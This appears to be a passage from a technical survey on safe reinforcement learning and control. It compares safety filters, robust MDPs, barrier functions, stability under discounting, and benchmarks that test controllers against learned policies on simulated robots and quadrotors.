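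With A2C and no remedy, the two arrangements had identical returns on all four tasks, as the lemma predicts. Both did badly on the pendulum, with 170 interventions per episode and a return of −177. A penalty raised the return to −25 at weight 0.5 but only to −156 at weight 2. The per-sample loss gave returns between −7 and −8 at every weight.

Penalties did not always help. On the navigation task, a penalty with weight 2 lowered A2C's return from −19 to −56 and raised interventions from 57 to 100 per episode, so the robot was not trading reward for independence from the filter. With TD3 on the pendulum, the plain environment-side agent triggered the filter only about once in a hundred episodes, yet a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. The final policy had almost no penalties left to avoid, so the penalty probably hurt learning earlier in training.

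### Evidence from other tasks

An earlier benchmark found that neither placement of the filter was consistently better. In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) trained simulated walking and running robots whose joints had limited power, with ten seeds per method. When both versions used TD3 with small batches and penalties, the policy-side filter had a higher return on the half-cheetah (7,306 against 6,787) and a lower return on the walker (3,292 against 3,767). Returns on the hopper were nearly equal. Kasaura and colleagues recommend the environment-side version as a baseline because it is simple and computes the projection only while collecting data.

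The flat critic can prevent an agent from learning at all, even though a neural network only approximates the flatness. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) put a barrier-function filter in the environment and trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32 instead of about 136. In one of these, the filter turned 55 percent of the action range into a single action, and the critic's values varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. A correction penalty with weight 0.3 fixed all four runs, but a weight of 1 only partly fixed one of them. The network's smoothing therefore cannot be relied on to prevent this failure when the filter changes most proposed actions early in training.

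Zhang and colleagues train their task policy with a filter in the environment and add no penalty or other safety term to the reward, so that safety does not compete with return in the policy's objective.

### Updates that ignore the filter

Some implementations mix the two arrangements by training the critic on executed actions, as in M_pol, but updating the actor as if there were no filter. The actor then relies on the critic's values for unsafe proposals, for which the critic has no data. In one of Kasaura and colleagues' tests, a robot arm with this mixture scored −4.7, compared with 17.8 for the environment-side version and 19.1 for the policy-side version. Kushwaha and Biron found that one of ten runs with a critic trained on executed actions stalled even with the penalty.

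Another shortcut evaluates the critic at the executed action but replaces the filter's Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if any change in the proposal changed the executed action equally. This would help in the one-step example, because the critic's slope of −1 would move the proposal from 3 towards 0.5. But if the reward kept rising beyond the edge, the proposal would grow without limit while the executed action stayed at 1. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, these useless changes could also worsen its actions in other states. Gros and colleagues show that leaving out the Jacobian generally biases the gradient.

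*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot crossing unfamiliar obstacle courses. All versions had the same filter as part of the policy and differed only in the Jacobian and a penalty for corrections. The table gives the share of successful runs as the courses became less like those used in training.

| Jacobian | Penalty | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
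| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Identity | yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | no | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | no | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The exact Jacobian was better in every comparison, although it is the one that loses rank. One reason may be that this filter combines all its conditions into a single constraint on three action variables. The projection then removes only one of three directions, so the agent can still learn from the other two. With the exact Jacobian, the penalty helped on the most familiar courses and hurt on the others.

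### Changing the projection or the update

Other methods change the projection itself to keep some of the lost information. *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, forms proposals during training with a softened projection, which penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. In the one-dimensional example, weighting the penalty nine times as heavily as the change to the action turns 3 into 1.2 and 5 into 1.4, so the two stay distinct. SAGE increases the penalty as training proceeds, which reduces the remaining violation but also flattens the slope.

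Kasaura and colleagues tested radial squashing, which shrinks all proposals towards the centre of the safe set. If safe actions lie between −1 and 1, a proposed action a becomes tanh(a). The slope of this function is never zero, but it is only about 0.01 at a proposal of 3 and 0.0002 at 5, so learning from distant proposals can still be very slow. Radial squashing matched or beat policy-side projection on several tasks in much less time, but it did poorly with soft actor-critic on two robot-arm tasks.

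Training can also avoid the projection's gradient. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) uses the critic to choose a slightly better safe action and then trains the network to output it. In the example, the critic rates actions just below u = 1 higher, so the method might choose 0.9 as the target and train the network to move its proposal from 3 towards 0.9. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies to imitate the safe actions that the filter executed, with more weight on those that turned out well.

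Imitation is meant to produce a policy that can work without the filter, but an equal optimum does not guarantee this. In M_env without a penalty, an agent that always proposes 5 earns as much as one that proposes 1, but the system executes 5 if the designer switches off the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence on the filter, although the dependence does no harm if the filter always stays on. Penalties can reduce the dependence. Kushwaha and Biron switched off the filter for quadrotor policies that they had trained with a penalty, and on each task at most 2.1 percent of episodes became unsafe on average.

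## What becomes of worst-case guarantees, continuous time and model knowledge?

An ordinary MDP can keep a worst-case safety guarantee if the disturbances are bounded and the model includes every one that can occur, but it cannot keep one about the return, because it averages the return over disturbances. It also omits the motion between time steps, and its definition does not specify how much the designer knows about the system.

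### Bounded disturbances

Suppose an engineer knows that the car's brakes can slip at most once in a run, but not how likely a slip is. The worst moment for a slip is the start of the stop, when the car covers v cells without slowing down. Stopping then takes

v + v(v − 1)/2 = v(v + 1)/2

cells, or six cells at speed 3 instead of three. The state has to include the number of slips still possible, since a car that has already had its one slip needs only the original distance.

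An MDP needs a slip probability, so the engineer has to make one up. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same safe set, because strict safety depends only on which next states are possible. But the value affects the expected return. Oh and colleagues see this combination of worst-case safety and average performance as an advantage. I agree, unless the application also needs a guaranteed return.

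A robust MDP provides one. It replaces the transition probabilities P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Taking the minimum amounts to letting an adversary pick the least favourable P.

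The uncertainty set 𝒫 determines how much of control theory's worst case remains. If 𝒫 contains every slip probability from 0 to 5 percent, a driver who always brakes from (3, 3) crashes with probability up to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. This bound allows for a wrong estimate of the slip probability, but it still averages over slips. 𝒫 reproduces the worst case over disturbances only if it lets the adversary make a slip certain.

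The best guarantee also depends on whether the adversary chooses once or at every step. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent in effect chooses repeatedly between two doors. Only one door leads to a reward, and it is always the same one, but the agent does not know which. With γ = 0.9, an agent without memory can guarantee a return of only 2.37, by choosing at random. An agent that chooses at random once and remembers the result can guarantee 4.29. If the adversary could swap the doors before every choice, memory would not help and 2.37 would be the best guarantee. An unknown payload is like the fixed doors, while gusts of wind are closer to an adversary that chooses at every step.

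Most algorithms for robust MDPs assume that the adversary can choose separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. This property is called rectangularity. For state-action pairs, it leads to a worst-case Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E[r + γV(s′)],

whose update is a contraction, like the ordinary one. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones that are generally compatible with such an equation. Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément proves. The rule "at most one slip in a run" is not rectangular over (d, v), because a slip in one state rules out slips in all later ones. Adding the number of remaining slips to the state makes it rectangular.

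Rectangularity can also make the model too pessimistic. If the car has one worn brake pad, its unknown slip probability is the same in every state, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different value in each.

Grand-Clément also shows that a rectangular robust MDP can be written as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, the players take turns, and the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities. If it chooses only for each state, both players move at once, so the agent may benefit from randomising. The same kind of game gives a worst-case version of the safety Bellman equation:

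V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w))}.

For the car with one possible slip, the solution is d − v(v + 1)/2, which is non-negative exactly when the car has enough room to stop.

### Unbounded noise

If every action in every state has at least a 0.001 chance of causing failure, any policy has at most about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The safe set is also empty, so the theorem about perfect filters, which requires a nonempty safe set, does not apply.

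Normally distributed noise has this effect because it is unbounded. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example x′ = u + w, where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the system is safe while |x| < 1. Even with the best input, u = 0, the risk of failure is over 30 percent at each step, and the probability of surviving ten steps is about 2 percent.

A system can have an empty safe set and still be very unlikely to fail. If the standard deviation in this example were 0.1, failure would require a disturbance of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³ per step, but the safe set would still be empty. An engineer could ignore disturbances above a chosen size and calculate a safe set for the rest, but the guarantee would then hold only while disturbances stayed within that bound.

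According to *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a system with unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability one. This is true if the noise keeps acting on the system, but may not be true of a machine that can switch itself off, such as the braking car once it parks. For systems that must keep running, both this paper and Cosner and colleagues limit the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, which is a chance constraint over a fixed period.

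Cosner and colleagues bound this probability with a barrier function that may fall slightly on average. Suppose that h starts at 9, can never exceed 10, and falls by at most 0.01 per step on average. An older method, based on Ville's inequality, limits the probability of failure within 100 steps to

1 − (9 − 100 × 0.01)/10 = 20 percent.

Their method also uses information about the size of the random changes. If h never falls more than 1 below its expected next value, and its standard deviation per step is at most 0.3, the bound is about 6 percent. A worst-case analysis would assume that h falls by 1.01 at every step, so it could guarantee safety for only eight steps. Using information about the distribution therefore gives a useful, though not absolute, guarantee for a much longer period.

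### What happens between checks

If a controller checks a car's position every 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 metres between checks. It could be half a metre before a two-metre-wide crossing at one check and half a metre past it at the next. If failures in the MDP are defined only by the car's position at the checks, none would be recorded, even if the car had hit someone on the crossing. The designer can fix this by making the cost c(s, a) depend on the whole path between checks, but this requires a model or measurements of that path.

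The same problem affects barrier functions. In continuous time, the barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, for example by requiring

ḣ ≥ −20h,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h per second. Take a car that can brake at 10 m/s² and let h = d − v²/20, the distance that would remain after full braking. At 30 m/s and 47 metres from the wall, h is 2 metres. If the car coasts, h falls by 30 metres per second, and the condition allows up to 40. But if the controller lets the car coast until the next check, h falls to −1, and even full braking then ends in a crash at about 4.5 m/s. A controller that checked continuously would have started to brake when h reached 1.5.

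Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin for the time between checks. With h ≥ 0 as the safe side, one of their conditions is

ḣ ≥ −βh/T + ηT/2, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

Here T is the time between checks, and η is the largest rate at which ḣ can fall. The first term keeps h non-negative if ḣ stays constant until the next check. The second allows for ḣ falling in the meantime.

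If the car can accelerate at up to 5 m/s², η is 7.5 m/s². With T = 0.1 and β = 1, the condition at h = 2 requires ḣ to be at least about −19.6. The driver therefore has to brake at about 3.5 m/s² or more, and h is still positive at the next check.

This margin takes up little space. At least one available action meets the condition unless h is below ηT²/2, or about 4 centimetres. The driver can then brake fully, which keeps h constant. The lost distance is much shorter than the 3 metres the car travels between checks because the condition already takes the current speed into account. But it grows with the square of T, so with one check per second it would be 3.75 metres. An older type of margin, based on how far the state can move between checks, is at least twice as large.

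*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin proportional to T to the discrete-time barrier condition. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead proves that the system stays in a slightly larger set if the sampling errors are small enough.

Changing the time step also changes what the discount factor means. A factor of 0.99 per step gives events one second ahead a weight of 0.90 if steps last 0.1 seconds, but only 0.37 if steps last 0.01 seconds.

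### Stability and discounted return

Control engineers often want a system to be stable as well as safe. Stability usually means that the system stays near a target state, and asymptotic stability means that it also converges to that state. A drone that circles its landing pad forever without hitting anything is safe, but it does not converge to the pad.

The standard way to prove asymptotic stability is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function L that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step under the policy:

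L(x′) < L(x) for every x other than the target.

A Lyapunov function leads the system to one state. It works like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. A barrier function instead keeps the system inside a set.

When the task is to minimise a discounted cost, the value function J seems a natural choice for L. It satisfies J(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γJ(x′), where ℓ is the cost of the current step. Rearranging shows that J decreases exactly when

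ℓ(x, u) > (1 − γ)J(x).

Without discounting, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive cost is enough. With discounting, J may increase even under the best policy.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². Without control, x doubles at every step. The optimal controller stabilizes the system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.3, it multiplies x by about 1.08 per step, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 10 after 30 steps. The controller that is optimal without discounting multiplies x by 0.38 per step and is stable. From the same starting value, however, its discounted cost at γ = 0.3 is 3.78, compared with 2.84 for the unstable controller. The unstable controller has the lower cost because control adds to the cost immediately,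 while the cost of later growth is discounted.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, under standard conditions, the optimal controller is stable if γ is close enough to 1. But raising γ can also cause instability. In an example with two state variables from *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), the optimal controller is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable below and above that range.

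Tests for stability can also be too strict. In the same example, an existing test based on the value function confirms stability only for γ of at least 0.97, while a new test by de Brusse and colleagues confirms it for γ of at least 0.30. Long and colleagues allow the Lyapunov function to rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average over several steps falls. They also add a learned correction to the value functions of trained reinforcement learning policies, and use this method to certify stability on standard simulated control tasks.

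With persistent noise, the state usually cannot settle at a single point. *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory* (2022) therefore studies whether the probability distribution of the state converges. Even this convergence requires conditions on the costs and transition probabilities that not every discounted MDP meets.

### What the designer knows

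An MDP definition includes the transition probabilities P but does not specify whether anyone knows them. A control engineer who has the equations of motion and a model-free learner that has only samples may be working on the same MDP, with the same optimal policy, but they need different methods and can justify different guarantees.

Brunke and colleagues include this knowledge in the problem statement. They describe a safe learning method as a map from prior knowledge and data to a policy. The prior knowledge may cover the dynamics, the constraints and the objective, each of which they split into a known part and an unknown part to be learned. The dynamics, for example, become f = f̄ + f̂.

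Their three safety levels can be ordered by how much knowledge they typically require, as well as by strength. In the table, the constraint function c is positive when the system violates the constraint.

| Level | Requirement | Knowledge typically needed | Example for the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III | c ≤ 0 at every step | a model and a bound on the disturbances | never crashes if the brakes slip at most once |
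| II | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step | a model and some information about the distribution of disturbances | rarely crashes if slips are rare |
| I | a limit on expected total cost, or a penalty for violations | samples of the cost | crashes rarely enough on average over many runs |

In the survey by Brunke and colleagues, methods that start with a model of the robot generally reach level II or III, while reinforcement learning methods without one generally reach level I.

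Level II as written here limits the risk at each step separately, so it is weaker than a chance constraint on a whole run.

Data can support a level II guarantee but cannot support level III on its own. Suppose a learner brakes 299 times without a slip. If the slip probability were 1 percent or more, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 1 percent. No number of further successes can show that it is exactly zero. Strict safety depends on whether a slip is possible at all, so the designer must determine that from another source, such as the construction of the brakes.

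Robust MDPs can use such data. The designer builds an uncertainty set around the estimated transition probabilities and finds the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Grand-Clément notes that the policy is at least as likely to achieve this return as the set is to contain the true transition probabilities. The same reasoning applies to safety. The 299 attempts give 95 percent confidence that always braking from (3, 3) leads to a crash at most 3 percent of the time.

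The designer may also not know the current state exactly. Brunke and colleagues leave state estimation out of their survey, and an ordinary MDP assumes the agent observes the state. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by one cell in either direction, a reading of (4, 3) could mean the car is at (3, 3), where it has to brake. The driver can stay safe by subtracting one cell from every distance reading, but will then stop earlier than necessary. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat such errors as the choices of an adversary who can change each reading by a limited amount. They maximise the ordinary return while requiring the return under the worst such changes to stay above a limit. This protects performance against sensor errors, but it does not guarantee that the system avoids the failure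 set.

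## How have controllers and learned policies been tested on the same tasks?

Researchers have tested controllers and learned policies on the same simulated robots, often with the same rewards and constraints. The controllers usually had a model of how the robot moves, while the policies were trained by trial and error without one. Differences in their results may therefore be due more to this extra information than to the method.

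### One set of tasks for both traditions

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a collection of simulated test problems for both controllers and learned policies. Its three systems are a cart that balances a hinged pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In each system, the task is either to hold a fixed state or to follow a moving reference.

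The control methods minimise a quadratic cost,

½ Σ [(x − x_ref)ᵀQ(x − x_ref) + (u − u_ref)ᵀR(u − u_ref)],

where x_ref and u_ref are the desired state and input, and the matrices Q and R weight the errors. The learning agent's return is the same number with its sign reversed. With all weights equal to 1, a cart that is 0.2 metres off target, with no other error, and pushes with a force of 1 newton has a cost of ½(0.2² + 1²) = 0.52 on that step, so the agent's reward is −0.52.

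Reversing the sign keeps the ranking of controllers the same only if the agent doesn't discount its rewards and all episodes have the same length. If a crash ended the episode, an agent that receives only negative rewards could raise its return by crashing early.

At the start of each episode, the software also supplies formulas for the equations of motion, the cost and the constraints. A predictive controller can use these formulas directly in its planning problem, while a model-free agent can learn without them. Each constraint has the form c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step, and the software reports the value of c after each action. A designer can therefore enforce the constraint directly in a controller or assign a cost of 1 to each violation in a CMDP. Safety Gym, the older collection, has constraints on the state but does not supply these formulas.

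Users can also randomize the starting state, masses and lengths, add noise or sudden jumps to the actions or observations, and apply outside forces such as wind. A configuration file stores these settings so that other groups can repeat the test.

### What each method knew in safe-control-gym

In 2022, Yuan and colleagues published comparisons of several types of methods. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) calculates the best feedback rule for a linear model and a quadratic cost. GP-MPC is a predictive controller that corrects its model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. PPO (proximal policy optimization), like SAC, is a standard model-free learning algorithm.

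| Method | Knowledge of the motion | Knowledge of the constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LQR | linearised model, with correct or overestimated parameters | none |
| Linear predictive controller | linearised model with overestimated parameters | formulas |
| GP-MPC | model with overestimated parameters, corrected from data | formulas |
| PPO, SAC | none | none built in |
| PPO with a safety layer | none | approximation learned before training |
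| Barrier-function filter | model with overestimated parameters, corrected from data | formulas |

The overestimated models had parameters 150 percent too high. GP-MPC still balanced the pole almost exactly as LQR did with the correct parameters, so the data compensated for the wrong model. On the drone task, flying a circle with a one-metre radius, LQR had fairly large errors because its linear model fits fast manoeuvres poorly. PPO and SAC followed the circle with slow oscillations.

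GP-MPC needed at most about a tenth as much data as PPO and SAC to reach its best performance. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match how GP-MPC performed before it had any data. After enough training, both performed about as well as GP-MPC at balancing the pole, and PPO also matched it on the drone task.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the reduced need for data largely to the prior model. The experiment cannot separate the model's contribution from the controller's, because no learning agent had the model. One could test this by first training PPO in a simulator with the same overestimated parameters and counting only the data it needs afterwards. Yuan and colleagues left careful tuning out of their study, and note that larger batches make PPO's training more stable.

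The safety measure was the share of time that the cart-pole spent violating a constraint. GP-MPC and the barrier filter needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce this share. After training, the share was about the same for all three, though their probabilities of failure may still differ. Plain PPO also improved but remained worse.

In another test, the drone's reference path went outside the permitted area, so the drone could not both follow it exactly and stay safe. GP-MPC followed the path less accurately to meet the constraints. The linear predictive controller, which could not correct its model, had more violations, and PPO with a safety layer did not balance accuracy and safety well.

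A wrong model can make a controller either dangerous or too cautious. Suppose the braking car's controller uses a model in which each braking step removes two units of speed. It would calculate that the car can stop from speed 3 within one cell, and would treat (1, 3) as safe even though a crash is unavoidable there. If the model instead assumed that the first braking attempt always fails, the controller would require six cells and stop early. The tests with GP-MPC and the barrier filter used overestimated parameters, so they show that these methods can recover from one particular error, not from any error of that size.

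When Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole, the model-based controllers LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than the model-free agents. But under random input noise, LQR and GP-MPC were no more robust than PPO or RAP, a method that trains against adversarial disturbances. GP-MPC may have done worse because it was set to act less often to reduce its computing time.

These comparisons include no CMDP method, so they do not test a cost limit against a controller.

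### Later tests from the same group

The group's later experiments combine control and reinforcement learning instead of comparing them. *Safety Filtering While Training* uses the drone from safe-control-gym and a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. A predictive filter uses an approximate model and a bound on the model's error to check the actions of a PPO policy.

The paper tests three changes to training. The filter corrects unsafe actions, the reward penalizes the squared size of each correction, and episodes begin only in states from which the filter can find a safe plan. Together, these changes eliminated violations during training, reduced the data needed, and improved the final flights.

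On the real drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path badly when the filter was switched on, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly. Both policies flew with the same filter, so this comparison isolates the effect of training with it. The agent trained with the filter also needed less training data, but that result is harder to interpret because only this agent benefited from the filter's model while learning.

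*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a 2026 tutorial co-led by a member of the same group, gives a smaller example. It trains DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm for choosing among a few fixed actions, to swing up a pole on a cart that must stay between positions −1 and 2.4. With a barrier filter, the agent stayed within these limits and reached high returns in fewer interactions than without the filter.

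The unfiltered agent's violations are unsurprising, because it lacked the filter's model and nothing in its reward marked −1 as a limit. The filtered agent's faster learning is more informative, but it may also come from the model, which keeps the agent away from positions where it would waste time.

### The same safe set for three filters

In the pendulum and drone benchmark described earlier, Krasowski and colleagues compared filters that use the same safe set in different ways. They calculated this set for each system in advance from the system's equations and, for the drone, a bound on the random disturbances.

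Krasowski and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone, then ran the trained policies for 30 episodes. The table shows mean rewards on the drone task for three of the five algorithms, without penalties for interventions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | No filter | Random safe replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection | Masking |
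| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The best filter depends on the training algorithm. Random safe replacement did best on average over the algorithms, and it did much better than the other filters with discrete PPO. But masking did best with TD3, and replacement by the fallback action did best with continuous PPO, where masking did worst of the four. Some of the gaps are no larger than the standard deviations, which reach 0.16.

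Unfiltered agents also varied widely. After training, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of 95 and 94 percent, but discrete PPO had no violations and earned slightly more than any filtered version in its row. Discrete PPO still had no safety guarantee, and 30 episodes can easily miss a rare failure. The methods differed much less on the pendulum, where most rewards were between −0.06 and −0.15.

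On the pendulum, the reward for continuous PPO with projection depended heavily on which actions the algorithm stored. The mean reward was −0.06 when it stored the proposed actions and −1.14 when it stored the executed ones. PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy, which did not choose the executed actions. TD3 can learn from other policies' data, and its reward was the same whichever actions it stored.

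The filters shared a safe set but did not all have the same actions to choose from. For continuous actions, the box that masking uses may exclude safe actions that replacement and projection allow. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, and the system then needed a backup.

The benchmark compares ways of protecting a learning agent but does not test a controller by itself. Calculating the safe set also produces a controller that keeps the drone safe, but Krasowski and colleagues use it only as the fallback. Testing it alone would have shown how much the learned policies add. In their filter experiment, Oh and colleagues also use control methods only to protect a learner.

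### A barrier filter against cost limits

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a control-theoretic method with CMDP methods. The tests use simulated running robots (a hopper, a walker and a half-cheetah) on Safety Gymnasium tasks that reward speed but assign a cost to exceeding a speed limit.

CAPSULE first learns a model from one million recorded transitions. The model predicts the change in state as f̂(s) + ĝ(s)a, so the action a enters linearly, as the barrier filter's quadratic program requires. The executed action is the sum of the policy's proposal, a second network's estimate of the correction that proposal will need, and the filter's remaining correction, which shrinks as the second network improves. CAPSULE trains the policy with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

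Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, and with FOCOPS, another constrained method. All methods had the same robots, rewards and speed limits, trained for one million steps, and ran with five random seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on the hopper and substantially fewer than the other methods on the other two robots. Narava and colleagues describe its returns as comparable, though Lagrangian TRPO earned more on the hopper and the walker while breaking the speed limit more often.

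CAPSULE had more training data than the other methods because it also used a million recorded transitions, which doubled its total. The comparison does not count any violations that occurred during the collection of those transitions. CAPSULE also needs a formula for the safety margin, whereas the other methods need only the observed cost. The reported violations come from ten evaluation episodes after each update, so they measure how safe the policies were over the course of training but not how safe exploration was.

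Narava and colleagues set the competitors' cost limit to zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) also does for its baselines. This makes the requirements match but disadvantages the Lagrangian methods. Slater's condition fails at a limit of zero, and the multiplier can never decrease because the cost is never below the limit.

The speed limit suits a barrier filter. If the braking car had a speed limit of 2 and no wall ahead, it could always hold its speed, so every permitted state would also be in the safe set and the raw margin, 2 − v, would be a valid barrier function. A running robot controls its speed less precisely, but its task still lacks the long delay between a mistake and its consequence that makes a wall dangerous, so the results may not carry over to collisions.

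CAPSULE does not guarantee that the robots stay under the limit. Its filter may relax the barrier condition, at a penalty, when no action satisfies it, and its confidence range for the next state contains the true value only with a chosen probability. The printed formula for this range also subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted state, when it should use the uncertainty to reduce the safety margin. For a speed limit, the subtraction lowers the predicted speed. If the prediction is 1.9, the uncertainty 0.2 and the limit 2, the filter would check 1.7 instead of the cautious value of 2.1.

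*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) compares two methods that both have to learn the motion. A simulated quadrotor with an uncertain mass flies a figure of eight in wind. Its height z and vertical speed ż must satisfy

1 − (z − 2)⁴/0.6⁴ − ż⁴/1.8⁴ ≥ 0,

so the permitted speed falls from 1.8 at the centre of the height range to about 1.5 at a distance of 0.5 from it. The new method, SafeCARL, uses a model that is linear in the action, as CAPSULE does. It followed the path more accurately than LC³, an earlier method without this assumption. SafeCARL therefore started with more knowledge of the system's structure, and the paper credits this knowledge for the improvement.

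### Quadrotor tests with more equal information

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tried to give PPO and geometric control the same information when comparing them. A geometric controller uses a fixed formula to calculate a quadrotor's thrust and rotation from its tracking errors, and a designer tunes only a few gains. The tests measure how well the quadrotor follows a path, not whether it obeys safety constraints.

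Kunapuli and colleagues examined four earlier studies that compared learned policies with geometric controllers. All four trained the learned policy for the stated objective, but none tuned the controller for that objective or on moving paths, and none gave it complete information about the path ahead.

In the new tests, both methods were optimized for the same objective on the same paths, and both received the next ten points of the path. PPO trained for 200 million simulated steps, while an automatic search chose the controller's eight gains. The table gives results over 1,000 flights for an ordinary quadrotor and one with a fixed arm. The maximum reward is 15.

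| Vehicle and method | Mean reward | Position error (m) | Heading error (rad) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor, PPO | 14.20 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| Quadrotor, geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
| Quadrotor with arm, PPO | 13.62 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Quadrotor with arm, geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control earns more reward than PPO, but it did so only on the quadrotor with an arm, and by a small margin. PPO corrected large starting errors faster but kept a small constant error, while the geometric controller's error shrank to zero.

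Speed mattered more when the quadrotor had to catch a ball. With 0.79 seconds to reach it, the learned policy caught the ball in 65 percent of attempts and the geometric controller in 30 percent. With about two seconds, both caught nearly every ball. The learned policy observed the end of the arm, while the controller observed the vehicle's centre of mass. This difference does not explain the gap, because a learned policy that observed only the centre of mass caught 72 percent of the fastest balls.

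The geometric controller's formula contains the physics of flight, while PPO had to learn it from the simulator. When Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both methods in a simulator without realistic motor behaviour and then tested them with it, PPO did far worse than the controller, with a reward of 2.94 against 12.71. When they included realistic motor behaviour during optimisation too, PPO did slightly better, with 13.05 against 12.60.

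*Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a learned policy with a predictive controller on quadrotors of different sizes. Both received one second of the path ahead, but the controller used a single, incorrect model that it could not adapt. The learned policy tracked better on every size and path tested. GP-MPC, which used data to correct its model in safe-control-gym, would have been a stronger baseline.

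## What makes a comparison of safety methods fair?

A comparison of safety methods is fair if it holds every method to the same requirement and either removes or reports differences in the information available to each method, the amount of data it uses and how carefully it was tuned. Several published rankings depend on choices that a reader could easily overlook, such as how to count cost, how many training runs to average or where to set the limit.

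### The customary benchmark

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expanded the older Safety Gym into what is now the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control. Simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes, press buttons, circle or run. They incur costs for entering hazard zones, touching pillars or fragile vases, crossing a wall or exceeding a speed limit. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

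In one comparison, each method's return is divided by that of PPO, which ignores costs, and its cost is divided by the cost limit. On a task where a four-legged robot has a speed limit, PPO's cost was about 958 in an episode of 1,000 steps, or 38 times the cost limit. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, had 98 percent less cost than PPO and 45 percent less return.

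Ji and colleagues compare implementations of an algorithm by dividing each one's average scaled return by its average scaled cost. This ratio does not match the CMDP objective, which does not penalize cost below the limit. A method with a return of 0.8 and a cost at the limit has a ratio of 0.8, while a method with a return of 0.5 and a cost at half the limit has a ratio of 1, even though the first method solves the stated problem better.

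### Discounted limits and undiscounted scores

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that runs its simulations on a graphics processor, making them 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. The paper defines its constraint as a limit on expected discounted cost, but its tests report the undiscounted cost of an episode and count a policy as safe if the average is below 25.

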